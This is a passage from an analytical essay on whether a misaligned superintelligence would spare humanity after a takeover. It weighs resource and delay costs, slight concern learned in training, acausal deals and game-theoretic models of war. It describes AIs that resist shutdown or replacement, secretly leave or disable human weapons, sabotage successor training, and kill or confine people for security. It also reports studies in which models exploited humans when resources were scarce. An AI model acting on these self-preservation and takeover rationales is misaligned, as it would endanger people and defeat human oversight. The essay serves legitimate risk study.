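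Earth would take time to reach these temperatures because the oceans would absorb heat. But an AI's industry might grow quickly. UC San Diego reports that the physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if humanity's energy use kept growing as it has in the past, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. By the formula above, that would take between 13 and 14 doublings of energy use, so an industry that doubled every year would produce that much heat within 14 years.

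Murphy meant the calculation to show that such growth has to stop, and people would stop it before the oceans boiled. An indifferent AI would stop only when the heat became a problem for its own machines, which could work at temperatures that would kill every crop.

How much heat an AI's energy use adds also depends on the source. Fusion reactors, or power beamed down from space, would add new heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, though dark panels on pale sand absorb somewhat more of it. Covering the Sahara with panels that convert 20 percent of the light would yield about 340 terawatts, so an AI might manage its first four doublings without displacing many people. There is plenty of spare sunlight, since all the world's solar panels, crops, forests, wild plants and plankton account for only about 0.5 percent of the sunlight absorbed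 at the surface, according to Asimov Press's *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*.

The AI would soon need more land than the Sahara. To generate 1,280 terawatts from such panels, it would have to cover nearly a quarter of Earth's land. This would avoid much of the heating, but the AI would compete with people for the land they need for homes and food.

### Burning the biosphere

Soares suggests that an AI might also burn living things for fuel. The whole biosphere holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules, according to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figures.

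Burning the biosphere would release about as much energy as humanity now uses in 24 years, which would be valuable to an AI with little else. But an AI that already had 1,280 terawatts would use that much in four and a half months, and one with 20,000 terawatts would use it in about nine days. The Sun gives off the same amount every 40 microseconds. These figures overstate the biosphere's value as a fuel, since they ignore the energy needed to harvest it and the losses in any engine that burned it.

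Soares thinks an AI might burn the biosphere for energy because extra energy early on could help it think, design and build faster, and so launch its probes sooner. Christiano accepts that this would speed up development slightly, but calls the gain a rounding error next to the time an AI would save by not having to keep Earth livable.

### What a delay would cost

An AI that wanted to spare Earth could move its growth into space before the heat became dangerous. It would lose time only if growth there were slower than on Earth.

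Suppose an AI could double its industry nine times on Earth but stopped after six and made the other three doublings in space. If each doubling took one week on Earth and two weeks in space, the AI would finish three weeks later than if it had stayed on Earth. If each took one year on Earth and two years in space, it would finish three years later. The delay depends heavily on how fast an AI's industry could grow.

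Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year", and by only hours or days if development were as fast as Soares and Yudkowsky tend to expect. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Both estimates are informal, and neither comes from a model of how such an industry would grow.

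For an AI that wanted to settle as much of the universe as possible, the lasting cost of a delay would be the galaxies it could no longer reach. The expansion of space carries some of them out of range every year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. A delay of *t* years would therefore cost about

*t* ÷ 5,000,000,000

of everything the AI could ever reach. A month would cost one part in 60 billion. A year would cost one part in five billion, and the loss would reach a billionth only after five years. Even the three-year delay in the slower example would cost less than a billionth.

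Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, containing at least 10²¹ stars. A year's delay in setting out would put about four of those galaxies out of reach. Even if an AI could save a whole month by burning the biosphere, it would gain only about a third of a galaxy.

The age of the universe provides a rough check on Ord's rate. The EA Forum entry on astronomical waste argues that, because the universe is more than ten billion years old, it would be surprising if much more than one part in ten billion of its value disappeared in a typical year. The Sun, which will shine for about ten billion years in total, uses up its fuel at a similar rate.

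On this scale, the gap in the swarm is negligible. Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one star out of 10²¹. By Ord's rate, the AI would lose over ten trillion times as much from a one-second delay as from leaving Earth its sunlight permanently. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that launching probes to every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the Sun's output, so an expanding AI would care much more about when its swarm was ready than about a small gap in it.

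An AI that never left the solar system, by contrast, would lose less from a year's delay than from leaving Earth its share of sunlight for the rest of the Sun's life. The Sun has about five billion years left, so the AI would lose one five-billionth of the remaining sunlight by waiting a year, which is less than half of Earth's share.

### Earth, a shelter or digital copies

An AI could keep humans alive without keeping Earth habitable. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight wish to spare people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while housing people in a shelter. Or it might scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt expects that the AI would give up less by sheltering people than by preserving Earth, and less still by scanning them.

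Feeding people in shelters would take far more energy than running digital copies of them. Suppose the people ate crops grown under lamps, the crops stored one percent of the light as food energy, and the lamps turned half of their electricity into light. Feeding eight billion people would then take 160 terawatts of electricity, which would require about 530 terawatts of sunlight on 30-percent-efficient solar panels. If each digital copy ran on 20 watts, about what a brain uses, eight billion copies would need 0.16 terawatts of electricity, a thousandth as much.

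| What the AI keeps | Sunlight it needs, terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with its natural sunlight | 174,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Everyone, in shelters with lamp-grown food | 530 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| A digital copy of everyone | 0.53 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

These figures leave out delay, which is probably the larger loss for an AI trying to expand. Once people were in shelters, the AI could let the climate deteriorate, so it would lose only the time needed to build the shelters and move everyone in. Greenblatt guesses that preserving Earth would still take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, while keeping people only as digital copies might take around a trillionth or less.

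Only the first of the three outcomes resembles the one promised in the separation argument. People in a shelter would depend on the AI for air, food and light, and would have lost nearly all other life on Earth. Greenblatt counts a digital copy as death unless the person would accept it on reflection, and many people would refuse.

An AI that wanted to save energy could also keep fewer people alive. A shelter for ten thousand people would use about a millionth of the energy of one for eight billion, and would still prevent literal extinction.

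### When the cost would be large

Even a short delay could matter a lot to an impatient AI. An AI that discounted the future by 10 percent a year would value everything it could build about 0.8 percent less if it came a month late. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be $1.3 billion. Even at a discount rate of one percent a year, the AI would lose about fifty million times more value from discounting than from the galaxies lost in that month. To keep the loss from discounting below a billionth of the total value, the AI would need a discount rate below about one part in 80 million a year, which would make it far more patient than any human institution.

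Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely. An AI that cared mainly about the next few years would gain less from seizing power if doing so took years, and would be more willing to accept a deal with humans. This helps people only before a takeover, because afterwards an impatient AI would have a strong reason to build on Earth as fast as possible.

An AI that wanted Earth itself would also lose a lot by keeping it habitable. Christiano's example is an AI that cares about turning this particular planet into a giant data centre. Other galaxies would be no substitute, so sparing Earth would mean giving up its goal.

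An AI that needed matter more than energy would give up more by sparing Earth. Earth makes up about three millionths of the solar system's mass, which is more than six thousand times its share of sunlight. If the AI could use only the rock and metal between the Sun and Jupiter, sparing Earth would mean giving up about half of its supply. An AI that could reach other stars would have plenty of other planets to use, so Earth would again be a negligible part of the available matter.

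If AIs were competing, a delay of days could be a serious loss, because the first to expand might take most of the available resources. Keeping Earth habitable might also require so little that an AI would overlook it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely get around to very minor priorities that need few resources and are unlike anything else they are doing, because organising them takes more effort than doing them. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would neglect humans for this reason, because a system managing a vast industrial expansion might be better than people at keeping track of small things.

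## Whether slight concern for humans would be enough

A patient AI that could gain the whole reachable universe would probably lose less than a billionth of it by keeping Earth habitable. For the AI to accept that loss, *w*, the weight it gives to leaving humans unharmed in the separation argument, might only have to be slightly above zero. This hope differs from separation because the AI would spare humans on purpose, wherever it lived. But the conclusion of the separation argument might still be true for this reason, even if premise 3 is false.

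### Soares and Christiano

Soares and Christiano argued about this in 2023, under Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares's case has five steps:

1. An AI that gives humans no weight takes anything that yields more than it costs to take.
2. Earth's energy and matter yield more than they cost, and dead humans cannot build a rival AI.
3. So a wholly indifferent AI kills everyone.
4. Making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as alignment, the whole problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend.
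5. Developers are not on track to solve that problem.

The essay argues for the first three steps but only touches on the fourth, as Soares acknowledges in the comments, and refers readers to two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, and the fragility of value is that a future missing even one important human value could be worth very little. Neither establishes step 4. Orthogonality means that an uncaring superintelligence is possible, but leaves open how often training would produce one. Fragility is about how good the future would be, and people could survive even in a rather bad one.

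Christiano thinks an AI might kill humans out of pure indifference but considers several other causes of death more likely. His reply runs roughly like this:

1. An AI that kills humans gains between a billionth and a trillionth more resources.
2. Even a very weak preference about human survival, for or against, would therefore matter more to it than the resources.
3. Minds form their preferences messily, and a messy mind is unlikely to have no preference at all about the civilisation that built it.
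4. So the question is which way its slight preferences point.

Christiano's evidence for the third step is mostly human behaviour. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He could see the probability that an AI cares a bit falling to 50 percent, but not to 10 percent.

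Christiano's argument is a better reason to doubt that AIs would be perfectly indifferent to humans than to expect humans to survive. If a slight preference were as likely to be hostile as friendly, half of the AIs with messy preferences would have a slight reason to kill us. His list of dangers includes AIs that don't like humans very much. The argument needs a reason to expect friendly preferences to be more common.

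Soares's answers show that the two agree more than their opening statements suggest. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expects it to build an optimised imitation of humanity, and he doesn't count that as sparing us. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether an AI's slight concern would extend to the people who already exist.

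### Concern learned in training

The most obvious reason to expect friendly preferences is that language models learn from human writing, most of which treats killing people as wrong, and developers then reward them for being helpful and harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares are doubtful. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement to their 2025 book, they guess that AIs won't adopt preferences from whatever concepts they read about. They suspect that adopting preferences this way is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal ancestry.

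Current models at least express preferences about human welfare. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the answers to calculate how much of one good a model would trade for another. GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. It also valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. These rankings are disturbing, but a model that holds them still prefers saving people to letting them die, and Christiano's argument requires little more than that.

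The exchange rates are not very stable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The median change in the rates was a factor of 2.47. A factor of two or three hardly matters if a trillionth of an AI's resources could be enough. But the models' judgements shifted most on subjective questions, including trade-offs between harms and self-preservation, which is more worrying.

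Some evidence also supports the claim that training produces messy preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they chose. Nearly all the models most liked questions that matched what they wrote when left to write freely, and they disliked real-estate work. Neither preference has an obvious origin in training. The results show that training can leave a model with preferences nobody asked for, though these were preferences about tasks, not human welfare.

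Whether concern would last is harder to test. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers taught a model with eight billion parameters compassion for animals in an extra stage of training. Further training to be helpful weakened the compassion significantly, while further training to write code left it intact. The test is fairly apt because animals are in something like the position humans would have beside a superintelligence, but it used a single small model.

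*Value Drifts* (2025) found that models' stances on topics such as immigration changed mostly in the early stage of post-training, when a model learns to imitate sample answers. Later training on preferred and rejected answers changed them very little. The study used two sets of sample answers, both meant only to teach models to follow instructions, but the same model took on different stances depending on which set it was trained on. So a model can pick up values by accident and keep them through later training. However, the long reinforcement learning behind o3 made its honesty depend more on what it predicted the grader would prefer, so heavier training may override values from earlier stages. No experiment has yet followed a model that rewrites itself, which is when Yudkowsky and Soares would expect any slight concern for humans to disappear.

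### Curiosity and history

Schmidhuber expects AIs to find life fascinating, at least until they understand it. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from the book's supplement, replies that a superintelligence could investigate the world without feeling curiosity. This misses part of Schmidhuber's point, because an AI that felt nothing might still study humans for useful results.

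A stronger objection is that studying living humans would eventually stop producing new results. An AI that had scanned everyone's brain could keep studying the scans, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could also build minds it found more interesting than ours. An AI that valued its own history might preserve human brains "in amber" or keep a record of how people's atoms had been arranged. Curiosity is therefore a fairly good reason to keep information about humans, but a much weaker reason to leave eight billion of them living freely on Earth.

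### Deals with distant beings

An AI might also spare humans because aliens it met as it spread through space might value them and pay for them. Soares finds such payment plausible, but thinks the AI would kill people and sell stored scans of their brains.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes a scenario in which humans align a superintelligence, settle much of the universe, and then run many convincing simulations of worlds like ours in which a misaligned AI takes over. A simulated AI that leaves its humans alone receives ten real planets, while one that harms them gets at most a server to run on. An AI that had just taken over the real Earth could not tell whether it was in such a simulation, so it would have a reason to leave humans alone. This is a form of acausal trade, in which two sides that have no contact each act on a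 prediction of what the other will do.

Let *p* be the probability the AI gives to being in one of these simulations, and suppose that sparing humans in the real world would cost it one planet. It does better to spare them if

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means that *p* must be above 1/11, or about 9 percent. But ten planets may be far too low an offer. A month's delay would cost an expanding AI about a third of a galaxy, so at *p* = 1/11 the reward would have to be more than three galaxies. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could afford that for some AIs, though more of its members might object.

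Soares criticised such hopes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He asks why distant beings would spend resources on humans in particular rather than on anything else, such as giant gold obelisks. Simulators might equally reward an AI for being good at pursuing its own goals. Beings who wanted more happy civilisations could create them with fewer resources in places that no hostile AI controlled.

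In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares adds that the outcome on Earth may already be nearly settled. If success depended on 75 coin tosses all coming up heads, there would be about 4 × 10²² failed worlds for each successful one. Even if the survivors gave up everything they owned, they could not offer one star for each failed world. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad, and argues that the successful world need only have resembled ours 200 years ago. This is a reasonable answer to the arithmetic, but the AI's choice would still depend on its guesses about people who may never exist.

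### When slight concern is not enough

An AI that cares slightly about humans could give their lives a small fixed value or reserve a small share of its resources for them, and the difference could decide whether they live. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research suggests an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. This AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. But at least 10²¹ stars are within reach, and at Ord's rate the expansion of space puts eight million of them out of reach every 21 minutes, so the AI would kill humans if sparing them delayed it by an hour. An AI that reserved a billionth of its resources for humans could accept a delay of five years.

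Concern for other minds could also outweigh concern for humans. Suppose an AI adds up the wellbeing of all minds, including digital ones that run on 20 watts each. Solar panels that captured all the sunlight that reaches Earth, at 30 percent efficiency, could power about 2.6 quadrillion of them, or more than 300,000 for every living person. The AI would replace us unless it valued each human over 300,000 times as much as a digital mind.

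The result is very different if value grows with the logarithm of a quantity, as in the curves Mazeika and colleagues fitted to their models' answers. A fall from eight billion people to one would then lower value by ln(8 × 10⁹), or about 23 units. A month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion of all other resources, which would lower value by less than a ten-billionth of a unit. If the AI gave equal weight to the curves for people and for other resources, humans would be safe by an enormous margin. But the models were answering hypothetical questions, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence's values would follow the same curve.

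An AI might also care slightly about humans but neglect to act on it, which Greenblatt considers possible but unlikely. Or it might act on its concern too inconsistently to protect them. Suppose that an industrial expansion involves 10,000 independent decisions that could each ruin Earth, and that slight concern has a 99.9 percent chance of prevailing in each. The chance that it prevails every time is less than one in 20,000. A firm rule adopted at the start would solve this, but the AI would have to care enough to adopt one.

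In current models, the link between preference and effort is weak. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first identified which outcomes each model preferred, such as saving 1,000 people in a particular country from terminal illness or saving 60 giant pandas from dying. Each model was then told that one of these outcomes would follow if it succeeded at an unrelated task. The models' preferences did not motivate them to do better. The models may have doubted that the outcomes would really follow.

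An AI can also set aside its concern for humans when acting on it would use too many resources. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, placed 11 models in a survival simulation where they could share resources, cooperate, or take a forbidden resource that humans critically needed. Some models behaved ethically, some exploited the humans, and others changed their behavior with the circumstances. Many behaved worse when resources were scarce. Slight concern would therefore be least reliable while an AI was still building its first industry on Earth. It would be more reliable once the AI had plentiful resources, but humans might not survive until then.

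Soares's worry about imitations applies even to an AI that acts on its concern. Suppose it wants "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might also count nearly all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy* compares this to how humans conserve nature. Many people who want to protect nature would, if they could, stop parasitic larvae from eating their hosts alive. An AI might likewise preserve humans but remove their loneliness, or their music.

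Something similar already happens on a small scale, since developers tried to make models helpful and partly made them want to avoid displeasing people. The models that Wang and colleagues tested preferred questions where an answer could be very helpful, but strongly avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. An unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so a model would choose that question over an otherwise equal one only about one time in seven.

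A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, and might not even like them, but it would respect the boundaries of those who already existed. This kind of concern would be harder to satisfy with an imitation, because making a better copy of people would not excuse violating the boundaries of the existing ones. Such respect is familiar among humans, who usually stop trying to help someone who objects. It is also closer than affection to the outcome described in the separation argument, because it would leave people to govern themselves.

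### Horses and chimpanzees

People often argue about slight concern by comparing humans with animals. Soares observes that the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and that the rest remain partly because some people enjoy having them around. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960. People had kept most of them because they were useful, until something better replaced them.

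People's affection for horses saved the remaining ones, which supports Christiano's view. It even saved Przewalski's horse, which died out in the wild in the 1960s and survives because zoos had kept a few. But most horses live where their owners put them and breed when their owners choose. An AI that felt about humans as people feel about horses might prevent human extinction and still take over.

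Chimpanzees were never useful to us in the way horses were, but people are fond of them. Many countries protect them by law, and donors pay for sanctuaries. This widespread goodwill has not protected them from everyone who wants something else more. People clear their forests, hunt them and pass on diseases, which has reduced the wild population from perhaps a million in 1900 to at most about 300,000 now.

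The comparison with chimpanzees is too pessimistic in two respects. Protecting chimpanzees requires some farmers, often poor ones, to go without land, whereas an AI with the resources of the solar system would give up far less to protect humans. Humans also train AIs and will at least try to make them kind, while chimpanzees had no influence on human values. The decline of chimpanzees is a better guide to a world with many AIs, where those that care slightly about humans would have to restrain those that don't.

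### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt has put rough numbers on these possibilities for a world in which misaligned AIs have already taken over. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from their own preferences or from deals with others. He puts the chance that a small motive would fail at around 20 percent, because of impatience, competition between AIs, or neglect. Together these give

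0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70 percent. He also sees perhaps a 30 percent chance of a strong motive, meaning one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure to 15 percent, which raises the result only to 72 percent.

The reader who proposed the AI with the points and stars puts the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent. That includes about 1 percent for preferences learned in training, 1 percent for deals with humans in other worlds, and 5 to 10 percent for deals with aliens. The reader argues that if developers could make an AI care about real people, they would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a good reason not to judge AIs that seize power by today's kindest models, but it treats alignment as nearly all or nothing. An AI could care a little about people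 while caring much more about something else. The reader also doubts that many aliens would care so much about humans in particular that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for their loss.

Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to want humans dead because, on reflection, they would probably endorse something less specific than a preference about the people alive now. The same reflection could also remove a slight wish to keep those people alive. A norm of respecting whoever already exists might survive reflection better, but Greenblatt's 85 percent figure doesn't separate such a norm from a vague liking for humanity.

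Even an AI with the strong motive might not leave people alone. A thousandth of the reachable universe is about 20 million galaxies, and an AI willing to devote that much to humans would have ample means to remake them to suit its preferences.

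## Whether fear of rivals would end the peace

An AI that wanted nothing from Earth might still have reason to fear humans. This fear need not be an emotion, since an AI that expects a loss and acts to prevent it behaves much as a frightened one would. Premise 4 of the separation argument is that the AI would lose more than it gained by fighting humans. The possible gains discussed so far are energy and matter, but the AI could also gain security. Humans might build a rival to it or try to shut it down, and a successful attack on them would remove both dangers.

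### A second superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would have a separate reason to kill everyone, because humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another. Humans might be no match for the first AI themselves, but the second AI could be. Soares thinks the first AI would find it easier to take humans apart than to make all its infrastructure robust against whatever they built next. It could instead watch people closely enough to stop every attempt, but he expects that to be much harder because they would try to subvert the monitoring.

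A head start would only partly protect the first AI. Suppose its industry doubles every year, and ten years later humans build a second AI whose industry grows at the same rate. The second AI's industry would stay about a thousand times smaller, and it would probably lose a war. But it might still get a thousandth of the reachable universe, by bargaining or by reaching some galaxies first. Even if the chance of this were only one in a thousand, the first AI's expected loss would be a millionth of the reachable universe, which is more than a thousand times what a patient AI would probably lose by keeping Earth habitable. So an AI in the asteroid belt would still have a reason to watch Earth.

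Christiano replies that a strong AI would need very few resources to guard against humans. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom on sharing the world with digital minds, agrees in the same thread. He argues that several superintelligent AI police officers for each human would need little energy compared with the human's own metabolism, and that they could also help run the place where the humans lived.

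A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, or 48 kilowatts for each of eight billion people. If each guard were a digital mind using 20 watts, that would power 2,400 guards per person. Five guards would use about as much power as the person's body.

Guarding would therefore take few resources, but an indifferent AI would still compare it with killing humans. Guards would use energy for as long as humans existed, whereas a war would end. If guarding took a trillionth of the AI's resources and left a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a thousandth of them to a rival, the total expected loss would be two trillionths. An AI that valued human survival more than that would choose to guard, but one that gave it no weight would choose whichever option had the smaller expected loss. Christiano's reply therefore supports the hope that slight concern would be enough, but gives little reason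 to expect an AI with no concern to spare humans.

Guarding would also produce a different kind of peace from the one Tipler describes, because the AI would not have left for good. The guards would have to keep people from building advanced AI, which would mean inspecting chip factories, data centres and research. People might otherwise govern themselves, but they could never repeal the ban.

### When the AI is still weak

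An AI early in its growth could not support such guards. If it controlled all the power that US data centres drew in 2023, it would have only 2.5 watts for each person alive. Even if a guard needed only 20 watts, far less than any present hardware would require, the AI could run just one for every eight people and would have no power left for anything else. It would also have few robots, and people could cut off its electricity.

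Christiano thinks that killing most humans might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, and finds this especially plausible for a weak AI. Such an AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or it might have no reliable way to make them harmless without killing them. A powerful AI would have better options, so killing people would give it a negligible advantage.

A weak AI might be able to delay a rival without watching everyone or killing many people, by seizing or wrecking the few factories that make the most advanced chips. But it would need chips too, and attacking the factories would probably prompt humans to try to shut it down. It would also need human workers, which gives it a reason to keep people alive for the time being. The danger seems greatest when an AI is strong enough to have some chance of winning if it attacks but too weak to expect to be safe if it doesn't.

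### Whether attempts at control cause the conflict

Svedic blames any conflict mainly on human attempts to control the AI. On this view, an AI that humans left free would have no reason to attack them.

The legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) why such attempts are likely. Under present law an AI is its developer's property, and the developer may retrain or delete it at will. Suppose a company has an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent. A replacement with an 80 percent overlap would be worth far more, so the company has a strong incentive to switch the old AI off. That would prevent the old AI from achieving its goals, so it has an incentive to resist.

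The police and perhaps the army would take the company's side, so the AI would be in conflict with nearly everyone. If it killed only the chief executive, it would face reprisals from a much larger group, so Salib and Goldstein expect it to try to disempower humans permanently. The company would get the benefit of a shutdown, while everyone else would bear most of the risk.

This is good support for Svedic's claim that control can cause conflict, but weaker support for giving up control. If a misaligned AI wanted Earth's resources anyway, leaving it free would only make them easier to take, so Svedic's advice is safe only if premise 3 is already true.

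Humans would also have to stop building AIs, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would. Developers earn nothing from an AI that leaves. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call that a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen startups would carry on.

Suppose nine out of ten superintelligences would leave and live modestly. The chance that ten in a row would do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Even that is too high, because developers would study why each AI left and change the training of the next one to prevent it. An AI's contentment therefore protects humans only if they build no more superintelligences after it, or if all its successors are content too. Yudkowsky thinks an international treaty could end this process by shutting down the development of superintelligence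 everywhere, but he doesn't expect ordinary competition between companies to end it.

The AI in the woods might also face a successor that wants all the sunlight, including the light that falls on the first AI's solar panel. So Soares's argument applies even to an AI that needs only a kilowatt. Such an AI might sabotage the next training run, pay humans to stop training new AIs, or hide and hope that no successor threatens it. Only hiding would leave humans alone, but the AI's safety would then depend on whatever humans built next.

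### Why both sides might fight when neither wants to

Wars destroy lives and property, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and rational leaders should look for it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states so often fail to reach one.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why states may not reach a peaceful deal. Each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may gain by bluffing. Or they may face a commitment problem: both would gain from a deal, but neither can trust the other to keep it later. He finds a third reason, that some disputes allow no compromise, less compelling because states can usually offer each other something else in return.

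*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies this reasoning to humans and AIs. Let *p* be one side's chance of winning and *d* the fraction of the resources war would destroy. That side expects a share of *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and the other expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If *p* is one half and *d* is 20 percent, each expects 40 percent. Any split that gives each side more than 40 percent, such as half each, is better for both than war.

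The deal becomes much harder if one side is growing. Suppose that humans and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide this decade and another 100 next decade. A war now would destroy a fifth of the total, and the winner would take the rest for both decades. Humans have a 70 percent chance of winning now but would have only a 5 percent chance next decade. A war now is therefore worth

0.7 × 0.8 × 200 = 112 units to humans and 0.3 × 0.8 × 200 = 48 to the AI.

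A deal that gave humans 130 units over the two decades and the AI 70 would be better for both. But humans can have at most 100 units this decade, so the AI would have to leave them 30 in the next. By then, the AI could expect 0.95 × 0.8 × 100 = 76 units from a war but only 70 from the deal, so it would break the deal.

A smaller promise would not help. Next decade, humans would expect only 4 units from a war, so they would do better to accept a deal even if the AI demanded nearly everything else. If they expect it to bargain that hard, the most they can count on from peace is 104 units, with 100 this decade and 4 the next. They expect 112 from going to war now, so they attack.

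The AI can work this out too. If striking first would raise its chance of winning from 30 to 50 percent, it would expect 80 units from striking and 48 from waiting for the attack. Neither side wants the other dead for its own sake, and neither has misjudged the odds. Fearon therefore attributes preventive wars to the inability to make binding promises rather than to unequal growth itself. The AI would be better off if it could bind itself to leave humans 30 units.

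Slower growth would remove the reason to attack. If humans still had an even chance of winning next decade, they could count on at least 140 units from peace. But Goldstein expects AI to grow fast as developers add computing power and AIs begin to improve themselves. He worries most about sudden jumps in ability, since gradual growth gives the two sides time to keep adjusting their bargain.

In the example, humans attack only if their chance of winning now is above 65 percent, so they would have no reason to attack a superintelligence that was already far stronger. Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power for a similar reason, and says that strategic models do not apply to people who step on anthills. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the LessWrong post that introduces the paper, thinks the real danger is more like a hurricane, which no one can negotiate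 with. The commenter adds that working out how ants might negotiate with humans would be a small part of the ants' survival problem.

That is a fair objection to applying the model to a finished superintelligence, but humans may have a period beforehand when they can still win and know that they soon won't be able to. The same reasoning applies between states. Another LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds a superintelligence. Such a war could happen even if the AI would have gone to the asteroids and left humans alone.

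### Would distance help?

Living apart could make peace easier by giving humans and AIs a clear border. Rivals often limit a war by stopping at a line that both recognise without discussion, such as a coastline or the border between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein fears that humans and AIs would lack such lines, because AIs might have no civilians or cities to spare in return for ours, and their computers might be inside human cities. He suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a dispute could at least be about its borders. The asteroid belt would be a much clearer territory, because it is 200 million kilometres away and no one could enter it by mistake.

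On Earth, distance also protects people because armies get weaker as they travel. In space, the AI would have the advantage, because humans would have to lift their weapons out of Earth's gravity, while the same gravity would speed up weapons sent by an AI in the asteroid belt. A rocky asteroid 100 metres across that hit Earth at 20 kilometres a second would release about 60 megatons of energy, more than the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

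Giving an AI the asteroids in exchange for peace would also shift power toward the AI, which would make its promises worthless later. Goldstein discusses bargains that shift power in this way, using Fearon's example of the Golan Heights. Whichever side held the high ground would gain a decisive military advantage, so neither could safely concede it. The asteroid belt would offer a similar advantage, along with raw materials. A seed factory that doubled its mass every year would be an easy target when it left, but not after 20 years of growth.

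If they understood this, they might refuse to let the AI go. An AI that expected a refusal might leave secretly, or disable human launch sites and weapons first. The move into space could therefore cause conflict rather than end it.

### Treaties and legal rights

A treaty would do little on its own. Salib and Goldstein point out that no court could enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because a successful breach would leave no court and perhaps no one to bring a suit. They model the situation without AI rights using the following payoffs, with the AI's first in each pair.

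| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual war. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

The most obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make an AI work for them, but they would have to treat it less badly. In the example, this gives an obedient AI 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI obeys because fighting back would get it only 1,000. Humans prefer making the AI work to ignoring it, which would get them at most 3,000.

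But a small change in the numbers makes this arrangement fail. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make obedience at least as good for the AI as fighting, humans would have to give it 1,000 or more, which would leave them with at most 2,999. They would then do better to ignore the AI if it left them alone, so no grant of this kind produces a stable peace. Humans could also withdraw the right later, and would be especially tempted to if they expected the AI to become more powerful than them. An AI that expected this would face the original dilemma again.

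Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could sell a vaccine design for some computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain because little would be at stake. Neither side would have to trust one enormous promise. If peace is worth 3,000 and each trade adds 3, then after 667 trades peace is worth more than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. This assumes that the AI keeps gaining from trade with humans.

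Giving the AI rights would not guarantee peace, because if either side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would also show the AI that humans understand the benefits of peace and intend to pursue them.

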